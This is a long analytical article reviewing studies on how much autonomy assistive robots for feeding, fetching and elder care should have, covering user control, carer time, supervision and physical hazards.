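The best-known test of autonomy in feeding is an older study, *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020). Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues invited ten people with mobility impairments, mostly from spinal cord injuries, to try an earlier version of the Washington arm. The arm fed them pieces of apple, strawberry and melon while an operator sat close by, ready to stop it.

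In every version the person chose the fruit. In the "low autonomy" version, the robot then asked them whether to skewer it vertically or at a tilt, whether to bring the fork in horizontally or at a tilt, and when to approach. Three "partial autonomy" versions each automated one of these phases:

- **Pick-up:** the robot chose how to skewer the fruit.
- **Timing:** the robot approached when its camera detected an open mouth.
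- **Transfer:** the robot chose the angle at which to offer the bite.

Participants tried each partial version twice, once without errors and once with a deliberate error that the robot corrected on its next attempt. The low-autonomy trial brought the total to seven. After each trial, they rated how much control they had over the meal, how much effort it took compared with the fully autonomous robot they had used earlier, and whether they would accept that effort every day.

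The ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the levels. Participants tended to find low autonomy more work than full autonomy, and automating one phase did not seem to help. This is unsurprising, because someone who no longer has to choose the fork's angle still has to choose the fruit, answer the other questions and wait for the robot between questions. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot and answered similar questions online. Their ratings fell when the robot made errors, but again no difference was significant.

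Bhattacharjee and colleagues also asked how many errors people would accept in return for more autonomy. On average, the participants in the laboratory would accept errors in about 30% of pick-ups and 25% of transfers. One might expect a larger gap, given where a transfer error could put the fork, but the participants had experienced only staged errors that were quickly corrected. The averages also depend on how they are calculated. Nanavati and colleagues reanalysed the raw answers using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one and concluded that a robot should pick up 80% of bites, which allows errors in 20% of pick-ups. For timing, the staged error was a five-second delay after the person opened their mouth. Nobody noticed it, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people react to a badly timed bite.

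One participant had a robotic arm with no autonomous features. He estimated that steering it to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes, while trials with the laboratory's system averaged 1.5 minutes. His figure is only an estimate, but Nanavati and colleagues' survey of earlier systems includes a measured case, in which one person teleoperated a mobile robot for ten bites at an average of five and a half minutes each. Steering by hand is therefore much slower than using an autonomous arm, though probably not always thirty times slower.

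### Does the study support its title?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that more autonomy is not always better, because participants did not prefer partial autonomy to low autonomy. With ten participants, the experiment is too small to establish this. A real preference could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the result does not show that the two levels were equally good.

The design also favoured low autonomy in one respect. The researchers assumed that people are experts at eating, so they tuned the robot to succeed with whichever skewering angle a person chose. Human choices therefore never failed, while the researchers built deliberate failures into the automated ones. The design favoured autonomy in another respect, since a real robot may not recover from a mistake at the next attempt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

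"Low autonomy" is also a misleading name, because the robot in that version found the fruit, planned its path and carried out every movement, while the person only picked from short menus. The study compared ways of sharing a few choices with a largely autonomous arm. Nobody steered the arm by hand, so the study is not evidence for teleoperated feeding, and the 45-minute estimate is a reason to avoid teleoperation for anyone who can use something faster.

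The clearest statistical result was that the six people with more severe impairments gave higher scores than the other four for control, for effort and for the average of the autonomy questions (p < 0.03). The analysis found no significant interaction between impairment and autonomy level, which suggests that this group rated the robot more highly whichever version they were using. The scores are therefore not evidence that people with greater impairments want more autonomy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people who can do more for themselves expect more of a robot. One man with a high spinal injury admitted that the robot had limitations but said it "totally beats going hungry".

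The participants' comments are more useful for design than the averages. One man disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. Another preferred the autonomous version until something went wrong, and then wanted the robot to ask him how to proceed. The experiment did not include this combination of high autonomy in the pick-up and low autonomy in the recovery.

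A smaller follow-up had a similar result for an earlier step, finding the plate when the user is sitting at an unusual angle. Karim, Nanavati and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics*, showed one man with quadriplegia three methods. The user could steer the arm until the camera was over the plate, steer it roughly into place and let the robot centre it, or leave the whole search to the robot. The man preferred the mixed method and said he would use it 99% of the time, though he would rather find the plate himself if the robot took more than 30 seconds to take over. He had seen only simulated videos, because the team had not yet built the plate-finding software.

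### Whole meals outside the laboratory

Feeding someone a full meal is much harder for a robot than feeding them three kinds of fruit in a laboratory. The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) describes the project's progress from feeding someone a marshmallow with a fork to two trials of full meals in 2024. Nanavati and colleagues ran these trials with two "community researchers", people with quadriplegia who helped to design the robot and are co-authors of the paper. Tyler Schrenk, who joined first, helped the team list everything that could go wrong, such as a cough, a shifted plate or food falling off the fork. He noted that users could solve many of these problems themselves if they had enough control. He died in 2023, months before a planned trial in his home, and his friend Jonathan Ko took over the role.

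In the campus trial, Ko and five other users each ate a meal of their choice in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. They could not steer the arm directly, but they could pause it at any time, and the app then offered choices such as retrying or going back.

The robot picked up food on 137 of 182 attempts, or about 75%, with large differences between foods. It picked up all 13 pieces of one person's grilled chicken but succeeded on only 4 of 17 attempts at another person's strawberry, because the soft fruit slid off the fork or rolled away from it. Transfer was much more reliable. The robot stopped where the person could eat the bite 94% of the time for one user and every time for the others. A typical bite took between 1 minute and nearly 2.5 minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

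Users resolved 47 problems themselves, many of them trivial. One man dealt with 22 of these, mostly because windows kept opening over the app on his phone. Researchers had to intervene 24 times, and nobody finished a meal without at least one intervention. Steering the arm would probably have prevented few of these interventions, since researchers were mostly restarting software, moving the plate or straightening the fork in the gripper.

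Some problems arose between one step and the next. The software once registered an error even though the fork had reached a man's mouth. He pressed "back" instead of "retry" by mistake, and the arm withdrew. Because he had left auto-continue on for the approach, the arm then detected his face again and brought the fork straight back. The team corrected this fault before the next meal. Another user forgot that sending the fork away was not automated and that she had to tap the screen, so it stayed at her mouth for about a minute while she chatted.

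The most alarming failure was a huge swing the arm made on its way to the plate during the third participant's meal. A researcher pressed the emergency stop, but it did not register, and a colleague had to shut down the control software. Ko's robot made a similar swing during the next meal, and his emergency stop worked immediately. The team then replaced a worn adapter on the button and programmed the robot to reject any plan with very large rotations. At the following meal, this limit blocked the only route the software could find in the time allowed, so a researcher had to relax it. Users had good control over ordinary mistakes, but recovery from the first swing depended on having two trained people in the room.

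### Ten meals in one home

Ko then used the robot at home for two meals a day over five days, and this time he could steer it. He ate some meals in his wheelchair and some in bed, with a joystick near his face and often a laptop in front of him. Researchers set up the robot, cut the food and monitored the software.

Reflections and shadows from home lighting disrupted the face detector so badly that Ko sometimes did not want the arm to approach his mouth by itself, because he was worried about his eyes. He first tried adjusting the conditions, once having a caregiver put a cap on him to stop his forehead from reflecting light. When such adjustments failed, he switched off automation for the approach alone and steered the fork to his mouth himself.

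Steering the arm took many small commands and was tiring, so Ko changed the position where it waits after picking up food. From the new position, he could bring the fork to his mouth by turning a single joint, which took one button press. This was still teleoperation, but it took hardly more input than the automatic version. A lower level of autonomy does not have to mean more work if the user can prepare the movement in advance.

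The robot sometimes failed to pick up food because its software could not find an acceptable path to the plate. The camera's mounting had also been damaged on the way to the house, which put the fork slightly off-centre and made food roll away. Ko responded by steering the arm to a better starting point and letting it try again, letting it bring the fork over the food and then steering the rest, or steering the whole pick-up. He said that he would have become frustrated with a robot that kept repeating a failed attempt, but here the problem was "within my control".

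Ko fed himself at all ten meals. In five of them, the robot picked up at least 80% of bites autonomously, and in six it delivered at least 80% autonomously. For the rest, he combined autonomy with steering. Without the option to steer, about half of the meals would not have met the team's standard for pick-up. An occupational therapist judged that he had moved from being dependent at meals to needing only a caregiver on standby.

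He did not want control over everything, however. When the researchers suggested that he could customise the robot's internal map of obstacles, he told them to automate it completely. He had also hoped to eat while working but could not, partly because he had to watch the robot. More reliable autonomy might have fixed that, but he also writes by dictation, which he could not do while chewing however autonomous the robot was.

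The trial is good evidence that changing the autonomy level at a single step can rescue a meal, but weaker evidence that most people would manage to do it. Ko is only one person, and he helped design the system, so he probably knew its controls better than an ordinary buyer would.

### Setting a level for each step

The eater should choose the food, since a robot cannot otherwise know what they want, but they need not choose again before every bite. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from Cornell University, developed after interviews with 21 people who need help with eating, that can follow a preferred order of bites the user describes in words. For someone who takes 22 seconds to mark a piece of food by voice, one sentence at the start of the meal could save several minutes. Spoken instructions also carry risks. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove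 Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) describes an earlier test in which 11 older adults directed an Obi through a language model. The system was slow to respond, and ambiguous commands made it do things the users had not intended.

Designers can automate the pick-up fairly freely because a miss does little harm, the user can see it, and steering a fork into a small piece of food is the hardest part to do by hand. The FEAST robot skewers solid pieces, scoops soft food and twirls noodles, so users should have to avoid fewer foods.

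Timing is harder to settle because it depends on whether the person is eating alone or with others. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, people preferred voice commands when eating alone and a screen when eating with someone else, though individuals disagreed about which was more disruptive. Talking would have triggered a robot that waits for an open mouth, so one of FEAST's two home testers created a new signal for social meals, which was to hold the mouth open for a long time. Kashyap and colleagues asked six people with disabilities to imagine using a robot in a restaurant. The participants wanted several ways to give it commands and wanted its own signals to be unobtrusive.

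*WAFFLE* (2025) tries to automate the timing of bites with wearable sensors. Its developers trained the system on data from 14 people without motor impairments, then tested it with 15 more such people against a robot that waits for an open mouth and one that feeds at fixed intervals. They report that it also performed strongly with two people with motor impairments. Two people are too few to show whether it works for the range of people who need feeding robots, so for now the eater should be able to turn such a feature off and give the signal themselves.

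The right setting for the transfer depends on the person's body. One of the FEAST testers, who has multiple sclerosis, prefers to lean forward and take the food from the fork. The other has a spinal cord injury with very little head and neck movement, and needs the robot to place food inside the mouth. Placing food inside the mouth is much harder for the robot to do correctly, and the person cannot easily move away if it goes wrong. Automating the movement is still reasonable, since steering a fork into one's own mouth is demanding. But the person needs to be able to start and stop it with a full mouth, so voice cannot be the only control.

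After a miss, the robot should report the problem and let the person decide what to do next, as one of the 2020 participants suggested. Software that monitors for such problems already exists. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a PR2 robot that delivered food inside the mouth while a program monitored each attempt. Nine people with motor impairments tested it, and Henry Evans used it to feed himself at home. Ko's experience suggests that after a failure, the person should be able to choose between steering the robot and having it try again.

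People also need to change these settings as their energy or illness changes. FEAST users can ask for a change in ordinary language. A language model converts the request into edits to the robot's behaviour tree, a branching plan of checks and actions. The system permits only certain kinds of edit and checks them for safety before the robot uses them. In January 2025 the two testers ate six meals with it at home over five days, with few interventions by researchers. Both felt more in control than when a caregiver fed them. Like Ko, they were co-authors of the study. Jenamani and colleagues also say that feeding systems need further progress before they can run for long periods without expert supervision.

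### What a simpler arm can do

The Obi is much simpler. The user presses one switch to choose the food and another to call for a bite, and the arm follows preset movements. Nanavati and colleagues list it as having no food or face detection and costing about $8,600, compared with about $50,000 for their own system.

The maker tested its third version, the Obi3, in ordinary homes, schools and clinics. *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, 2026) reports results from 15 adults and children with severe impairments in both arms, who used the robot for at least five meals in a week. Their average impairment score fell from 3.80 to 0.60, where 0 means independent feeding. Those old enough to complete a standard usability questionnaire gave the robot 82.8 out of 100, where 68 is average. The study recorded no injuries or malfunctions.

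These figures warrant some caution because the company ran the study and employs its author, its staff screened the participants, and nobody has validated the impairment scale. The trial also excluded people whose cognitive impairments would have prevented them from taking part meaningfully. Even so, this simple arm fed participants everyday meals for a week with only remote support, while researchers had to intervene in every meal of the Washington campus trial.

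The Obi avoids many errors by leaving difficult decisions to people. A caregiver puts suitable food in the bowls and sets where the spoon should stop. The eater chooses what to eat, waits for the right moment and leans in. This works for someone who can reach the spoon, but the FEAST tester who needs food placed inside the mouth cannot use the Obi. That person needs the more autonomous arm to eat without being fed by a caregiver.

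## Measuring what more autonomy gains

The Obi's maker scored how independently people ate, while the University of Washington team counted bites and how often researchers had to step in. A buyer can't tell from these figures what they would gain by paying for the more autonomous arm. Before paying, a family or care home should decide what they want the extra autonomy to improve, then measure that with and without the extra autonomy.

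### What to record

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task time | Minutes from the request to the finished task, including set-up and recovery from errors | A fast robot may still keep a carer in the room |
| Success rate | Share of attempts that finish the task, and how many of them needed a rescue | If everyone succeeds at every level of autonomy, it shows no difference between levels |
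| Number of inputs | Presses, clicks or spoken commands per task | One press can cost one user more effort than 20 cost another |
| Mental workload | The person's ratings of demand, effort and frustration | A low rating may mean that the person has stopped paying attention |
| Awareness of the surroundings | Whether the person noticed what mattered, such as an object on the floor | People often don't know what they missed |
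| Carer time freed | Minutes the carer can spend elsewhere, less those spent preparing, watching and rescuing the robot | The work may have moved to a colleague or a remote operator |
| Satisfaction | Ratings, and whether people keep using the robot | Someone who has tried only one version cannot compare |

Task time is the easiest of these to record, but it is a poor guide by itself. Suppose one robot takes four minutes to fetch a drink while the carer is in another room, and a second takes one minute but needs the carer beside it. Only the slower robot frees the carer. The user may not mind the extra three minutes if the alternative is waiting half an hour for someone to come. Average times can also leave out failures, because researchers sometimes time only successful attempts.

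### Less effort without more satisfaction

A small trial in Florida shows how far these measures can diverge. For *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to use a robotic arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. Participants used the arm to pick up six household objects, including a cereal box and a remote control, from a shelf at counter height and another near the floor.

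In the study Kim and Behal describe in *Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients*, the researchers randomly split the participants into two groups of five. The manual group used 18 buttons to move and turn the gripper. The automatic group centred the object in the camera picture and clicked on it, and the arm then planned and made the grasp.

Rupp and Behal (2022), in *Cyber Human Interaction*, report that none of the ten participants could reach the lower shelf without the robot, and all ten completed every task with it. The success rate therefore did not differ between the two modes, but the automatic group needed far fewer clicks.

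Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, described the automatic mode as faster, but the team's 2012 article reported comparable times by the end of the study. Practice probably explains most of the difference. Over the three weeks, the manual group became significantly faster and used fewer clicks, while the automatic group improved significantly only in clicks, so a one-afternoon trial would have exaggerated how much time autonomy saves.

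The best-known result concerns satisfaction, which the team measured with a questionnaire on how a device affects a person's competence, adaptability and self-esteem, scored from −3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00, even though the automatic group had the easier job. Rupp and Behal later wrote that users preferred manual control, which goes beyond the data. The team gave no significance test, and with five people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.67 in the automatic one, a gap of 0.19 could easily be chance. Each group also rated only its own mode, so nobody was choosing between the two. The safer conclusion, from the 2012 article, is that satisfaction did not rise in line with the effort saved.

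Satisfaction in the automatic group fell steeply as the number of clicks rose (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group it hardly changed (−0.30). People may forgive their own mistakes more readily than a machine's. If so, a more reliable automatic mode might have closed the gap. The arm in this trial used computer vision from around 2010. Five people per group is too few to be sure of either point.

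Rupp and Behal's explanation draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people need to make their own choices and to do difficult things well. Someone with a severe disability has fewer opportunities for both, so steering the arm may be rewarding in itself, whereas an able-bodied person would happily leave the chore to the robot. The trial did not test the theory, though the explanation fits the exit interviews, in which users thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge.

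### Simple errands and complicated ones

When the operator is a carer, getting the job done matters more than enjoying the steering. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues, 2022), 20 people played a caregiver visiting an older person through a telepresence robot. They drove it around a test apartment in Sweden, where a humanoid robot played the resident.

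In the assisted teleoperation mode, participants steered with a mouse and the robot slowed down near obstacles. In the autonomous mode, they clicked on a map and the robot drove there on its own, though they could return to steering at any time. The simple errand was to find the resident, exchange greetings and drive back to the charger. The complicated one included checking the front door and the kitchen tap and looking for trip hazards on the floor. Everyone did both errands in both modes.

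Olatunji and colleagues conclude that autonomy improved performance on the simple errand and steering improved it on the complicated one. They base this on how successful people felt, but the number of people who completed everything does not follow the same pattern.

| | Simple, steering | Simple, autonomous | Complicated, steering | Complicated, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating of success (out of 5) | 3.74 | 4.32 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
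| Frustration (out of 5) | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.75 | 2.32 |
| People who completed every part (of 20) | 19 | 17 | 10 | 11 |

Differences of one or two people are too small to favour either mode. The 4.50 is more worrying, because participants gave themselves this rating, their highest, for the complicated errand when steering, although half of them had left part of it undone. Only eight people noticed a fall hazard in the robot's path when steering, and nine in the autonomous mode. Some skipped the floor check, possibly because they thought they had already seen enough of the floor. A daughter checking on her father this way could finish satisfied and miss a bunched-up rug in his hallway, so a buyer should test awareness by placing real objects and counting how many people find them.

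The two modes also overlapped. In the autonomous mode, nine people switched to steering during the complicated errand, some because the robot was stuck and others because they could not tell what it was doing. If someone steered for more than half of the errand, the researchers counted it as completed by steering. They counted collisions only when people were steering, although the robot also bumped into things by itself because its laser scanner detected objects at only one height. They list completion time among their measures but report no times. The test statistic they report for mental demand corresponds to a p-value of about 0.21, not the 0.009 printed beside it.

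The study is more useful for showing how people combine the modes. Several people used the map to send the robot to a room and then steered it to look around. This is variable autonomy, in which the level of autonomy changes during use. But the 20 participants averaged 29 years old and 14 had a technical background, so an ordinary caregiver might find the switching harder.

Gutman (2021), in *Levels of automation in a robot assistant for elder care*, tested a robotic arm with older people. In her first experiment, 14 people aged 62 to 86 set a table with the arm, at two levels of automation and with more or less information about what the robot was doing. Performance was consistently better at the higher level, and she recommended giving less information to avoid confusing people. In the second, 21 people aged 70 to 86 cleared a table with the arm at three levels of automation. They preferred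 recorded voice messages to lights and a screen.

Although performance was better at the higher level of autonomy, Gutman concluded that older people do best when the robot helps and they also take part. She worried that a robot that does everything could leave its user idle and bored, and in time less able to do the task. An hour of table-setting cannot test for that loss of ability, because skills fade over months.

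The pandemic then prevented her from recruiting older people, so in a third experiment 80 students played caregivers and assembled something with the robot. Those who had other work to do at the same time preferred more automation because it let them divide their attention. A carer with other jobs waiting will probably also want the robot to do more by itself, but an older man laying his own table may get much of the benefit from taking part. A trial should therefore record the measures separately for older people and carers.

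### The feeling of being in control

Sense of agency is a person's feeling of controlling their actions and the consequences. It differs from satisfaction, since someone can be pleased with a meal without having felt in charge of it. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) measured how the sense of agency changes as a robot takes over more of a movement.

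Their 24 participants used a joystick to guide an arm towards a can. The computer blended each joystick command with its own:

movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

At α = 0 the person steers alone, and at α = 1 the robot sets the direction. At 0.25, a quarter of the command comes from the robot. Participants tried five settings from 0 to 1 without knowing which they had. After each one, they rated four statements, including one about whether the arm moved as if it were "obeying my will".

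As α rose, sense of agency fell and the gripper took a shorter path to the can. Across all the trials, longer paths went with a stronger sense of agency (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues describe this as a possible trade-off between performance and agency, but path length is a narrow measure of performance that does not show whether people grasped the can more often. The robot's own command was always a straight line to the can, so giving that command more weight would shorten the path almost automatically. The robot also had the correct target, which it would have to infer in a real kitchen. A wrong inference could lengthen the path and annoy the user.

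The loss of agency may also be specific to this arrangement. Even at α = 1, the arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, so participants could push one way and watch the arm go another. Collier and colleagues measured the angle between the two directions and found it was larger on average when people felt less in control. They suggest that a robot could monitor this angle during use. But someone who clicks on a can and then watches the arm fetch it has no such mismatch to notice, so we can infer little from this result about the kind of automatic mode tested in Florida.

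Some trials at high autonomy settings had both a nearly straight path and an agency score above neutral, so designers may not have to give up much of either.

Collier and colleagues also let people set α themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of 192 trials, and people never changed the setting in two-thirds of trials. Only 4.7% of trials were entirely manual, while about 20% were near full automation. Many people will evidently keep whatever level the manufacturer sets, particularly if changing it means paying attention to one more control.

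Other studies find that people favour moderate automation. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), errors in a task shared with a robot fell with each increase in automation, but people's sense of agency and absorption in the task were highest at moderate levels. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), Goldau, Pascher and colleagues tested a shared-control arm with 24 wheelchair users at a German trade fair, then asked how much automation they would like, from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels, though participants agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential.

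The trade-fair result comes from wheelchair users, the people such arms are meant for, whereas Collier and colleagues recruited from a general pool and warn against applying their findings directly to people with disabilities. But the wheelchair users had just tried shared control at the stand and had not tried a fully automatic arm there. They were rejecting the idea of full automation, and trying it might strengthen or weaken their objection.

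### Supervising a robot that rarely fails

The better automation works, the less practice its supervisor gets at correcting it and the less reason they have to pay attention. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on human operators, calls this the "automation conundrum". A carer who has watched a feeding arm complete 500 bites will probably be looking elsewhere during the next one. If that bite goes wrong, she must notice, work out what the arm is doing and remember how to stop it.

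The main quantitative evidence comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a function or takes over a later one, such as making decisions as well as gathering information. According to the summary in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), routine performance improved and workload fell as the degree of automation rose. But people became less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take over, which researchers call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

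Some automation can work better than none. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes earlier work by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who found that people performed best at low to intermediate levels of automation. Higher levels made it harder to recover from failures, and fully manual control hurt performance and increased workload. In one of the best arrangements, the person and the machine shared the monitoring and planning, and the person made the final decision.

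A low workload score from a carer may therefore mean that the robot is good, or that the carer has stopped supervising it. *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted drivers, points out that having too little to do can lead to fatigue and loss of vigilance.

How well these findings apply to care depends on what happens when the robot fails. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in complex workplaces, and a care home is less orderly than most experiments. But in some ways its risks are smaller. If a feeding arm stops, the carer can switch it off and use a spoon instead of taking over the arm, and she stays practised at this by feeding other residents. The person eating is also watching the fork and has a strong reason to notice if it goes wrong.

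In other ways the risks are greater. A control-room operator's job is to watch the system, while a carer usually has several other jobs and may be in the next room. If a feeding robot fails, the carer can pick up a spoon, but there is no such simple fallback if an autonomous lifting aid fails with someone in the air. Someone with advanced dementia could not act as a second supervisor. The lumberjack effect is therefore a greater concern for lifting than for feeding, and for a robot that works unwatched than for one whose user confirms each step.

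The supervisor's training matters too. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot exploring an area, and researchers simulated what would have followed each intervention. Experienced operators improved the robot's coverage the most, while some novices made it worse. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better when left alone, but the interaction between scenario and expertise was not significant, so that exception is only a hint. Still, a new night worker with an emergency stop button is a weaker safeguard than the engineer who demonstrated it.

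After a few weeks of trouble-free use, the home can test this directly by staging a harmless failure, such as an arm that stops halfway with an empty fork. Managers should then record how long it takes anyone to notice, whether that person does the right thing, and how long the resident waits. The test should wait a few weeks because on the first day staff have just finished their training and are expecting trouble.

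### When a person can give only a few commands

The satisfaction studies can make manual control seem more attractive than it is for many users. A gripper can move in three directions and turn in three ways. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) explains that people using limited interfaces must switch between modes that each control only some of these movements. Many of their inputs therefore change the mode without moving the arm.

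Suppose someone can press a head switch four times a minute. If steering the arm to a remote control takes 40 presses, she needs ten minutes of continuous effort, and a slip near the end could add several more minutes. If she can choose the remote on a screen and confirm with three presses in total, her part takes less than a minute. The user who estimated 45 minutes for one hand-steered bite was describing the same problem.

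Autonomy helps most with difficult movements. *Assistive Robotic Manipulation Performance Evaluation between Manual and Semi-Autonomous Control* (2016) found that partly automated control was significantly faster than manual control at turning a knob, picking up a ball and grasping a bottle. In the Florida trial, manual users took longer and clicked more to reach the lower shelf, where the gripper blocked their view, but shelf height made no significant difference to the automatic group. Some manual users confused one kind of rotation with another, and Kim and Behal concluded that people with poor visual perception definitely needed the automatic mode.

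Steering takes more than hand strength. Rupp and Behal describe a study of 89 people without disabilities, aged 18 to 63, who operated the same arm by hand. Dexterity, eyesight, spatial ability, working memory and speed of thinking all helped predict how well they did, and older participants took longer. Illness and age can reduce all these abilities, so a robot that its user must steer may exclude the people who most need it.

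The preference studies mostly omit people who can barely operate a switch. The Florida team required participants to pass a cognitive test and to be able to drive a powered wheelchair. Goldau and colleagues excluded anyone who could not see or wear the smart glasses, and visitors to a trade fair are probably fitter than people who cannot leave home. The participants' preference for the middle of the scale is good evidence about people who can steer a robot arm. For someone who can barely operate a switch, more robot autonomy may be the only way to decide anything, because it lets them use their few inputs to choose what they want instead of to angle a gripper.

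### Counting a carer's time

The other strong argument for autonomy is that carers are tired and there are too few of them. To test whether a robot helps, a home can take the minutes a task used to take and subtract the minutes the carer still spends preparing, watching, rescuing and cleaning the robot.

Whether a feeding robot saves a carer time usually depends on whether she has to watch it. At the speeds in the Washington campus trial, a meal of 30 bites would take between 30 and 75 minutes. Suppose a carer could feed the same person by hand in 30 minutes. If she has to sit beside the robot throughout, she saves no time and may take up to 45 minutes longer. If she spends ten minutes setting it up and five cleaning it, and can safely leave in between, she saves 15 minutes even at the slowest speed.

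Freed time also varies in how useful it is to the caregiver. Jonathan Ko still needed a caregiver on standby at meals, who could do other things nearby but could not go out. Brenda Marquis values a half-hour grocery trip much more than she would the same time spent within earshot of her husband. A diary kept for a few weeks before and after the robot arrived would be much stronger evidence of the hours it saves than her estimate.

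Counting only minutes can be badly misleading at night, because a carer who gets up for a two-minute false alarm at 3 a.m. can lose an hour's sleep. A trial should therefore count awakenings too. It should also compare the robot with the care people actually get at that hour. The wife whose husband tried to get out of bed with a broken hip could not have stayed alert every night for months. A sensor that misses one in 20 attempts to get out of bed may be much better than a sleeping carer, even if it is much worse than an attentive nurse.

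The case for autonomy is strongest here because the robot takes over watching, which exhausted people do badly. But if the wife sleeps soundly because she trusts the alert, she won't know about the attempts it misses. The family or the supplier has to look for those separately, for instance by checking a week of recordings against the alarms, if this doesn't violate the husband's privacy.

In a care home or hospital, the count should cover the whole shift and everyone involved. A delivery robot may save a nurse ten minutes but take six minutes of a porter's time, because someone has to load it, charge it and free it from a lift. If a remote operator handles the difficult moments, that time counts as labour too, even though the operator is not on the ward's payroll. The trial should run for months, since the Florida participants were still getting faster in their third week. Managers should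 also record what staff do with the time they gain, because a table of minutes saved doesn't show whether those minutes were spent talking to residents or cut from the rota.

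## Weighing the harm a more autonomous robot could do

A family or care home has to weigh the time a more autonomous robot saves against the harm it could do. Autonomy affects how often a robot makes mistakes and how often someone stops them in time. How bad a mistake can be depends on the task and on the robot's weight, speed and strength, and seldom on how autonomous it is.

| Hazard | Effect of more autonomy | Main reason |
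|---|---|---|
| Collision | Raises or lowers it | Software may brake sooner than a person steering by camera, but nobody may be watching the robot's path |
| Crushing | Usually raises it | A carer at the controls can see a trapped arm |
| Falling humanoid | Hardly changes the chance of a fall | The machine has to balance itself at every level |
| Wrong person or wrong medicine | Usually raises it | The robot replaces someone who knows the resident |
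| Missed emergency | Lowers it if nobody was watching, raises it if someone was | The robot's sensors add to a carer's attention or replace it |
| Misread speech | Raises the harm from each mistake | The robot acts on what it understood before anyone can correct it |
| Private data | Usually raises the amount collected | A robot that starts tasks unasked has to keep sensing |

### Collisions, crushing and falls

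A robot that steers itself can be safer than one steered remotely, because a person steering through a camera sees little to either side. But the software can only avoid obstacles that its sensors detect, as the collisions in Olatunji and colleagues' telepresence trial showed.

A lifting or feeding robot has to touch the person to do its job, so it cannot avoid crushing them just by keeping its distance. It needs to detect when contact has become too strong. A force limit, like the one on the Washington feeding arm, reduces the harm whether the robot or a person is in control.

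A two-legged humanoid can fall whether a person or a program decides where it walks. In August 2026, Landymore reported in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* that a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. In a home, a person with limited mobility may be unable to move out of the way of a falling robot, a danger identified in the Associated Press account in the Los Angeles Times. Autonomy matters here mainly because an unsupervised humanoid can fall when nobody is there to keep people clear or help afterwards.

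Humanoids have already frightened and kicked people in public. The Indian Express' *'Tech needs manners'* (2026) describes how an older woman in Macau was looking at her phone on a narrow pavement in March 2026 when she was frightened by a humanoid behind her. She was uninjured but went to hospital as a precaution. The robot's operator said it had simply waited for her to move. It was running partly on programmed instructions and partly under remote supervision, so the fright can't be attributed to either full autonomy or a lack of autonomy. A care robot that comes up behind someone unsteady could startle them into falling without touching them.

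Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), an article in a Romanian newspaper, covers two other cases. In China, a humanoid kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He avoided a second kick and was unhurt. In a Russian electronics shop, a customer pushed a humanoid, which then moved towards him and made kicking movements until staff stepped in. The newspaper points out that the footage does not show whether the robot chose to do this, since its program, its contact sensors or a remote operator could have produced the movements. The Chinese case still shows that a robot's dangerous movement can also knock the controls out of the operator's reach.

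These incidents come from news coverage, not a search of adverse-event databases, and none happened in care, so they cannot show how often care robots injure people. News coverage also favours accidents that look dramatic on video over harms such as someone being given the wrong tablet or a recording being leaked. Research has a similar slant towards physical safety, which was the subject of most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025). There was less work on cybersecurity, standards and social effects.

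### Medicine, alarms, speech and private data

A robot that reminds someone to take medicine has fewer chances to do harm than one that hands them the medicine. Smiley, who has a relative in assisted living, notes in the personal essay *Why AI Robots Won't Solve Our Elder Care Crisis* that a $10 watch can give reminders. The difficult parts are filling the pill box correctly, making sure the person swallows the tablets, preventing a second dose, and checking blood pressure when the day's dose depends on it. A robot that takes over these jobs needs to know who is in front of it, what they should take and what they have already taken. A carer who has known the resident for years knows much of this without effort. A new night worker with 30 residents may not, and a robot that checks every label could make fewer mistakes than she does.

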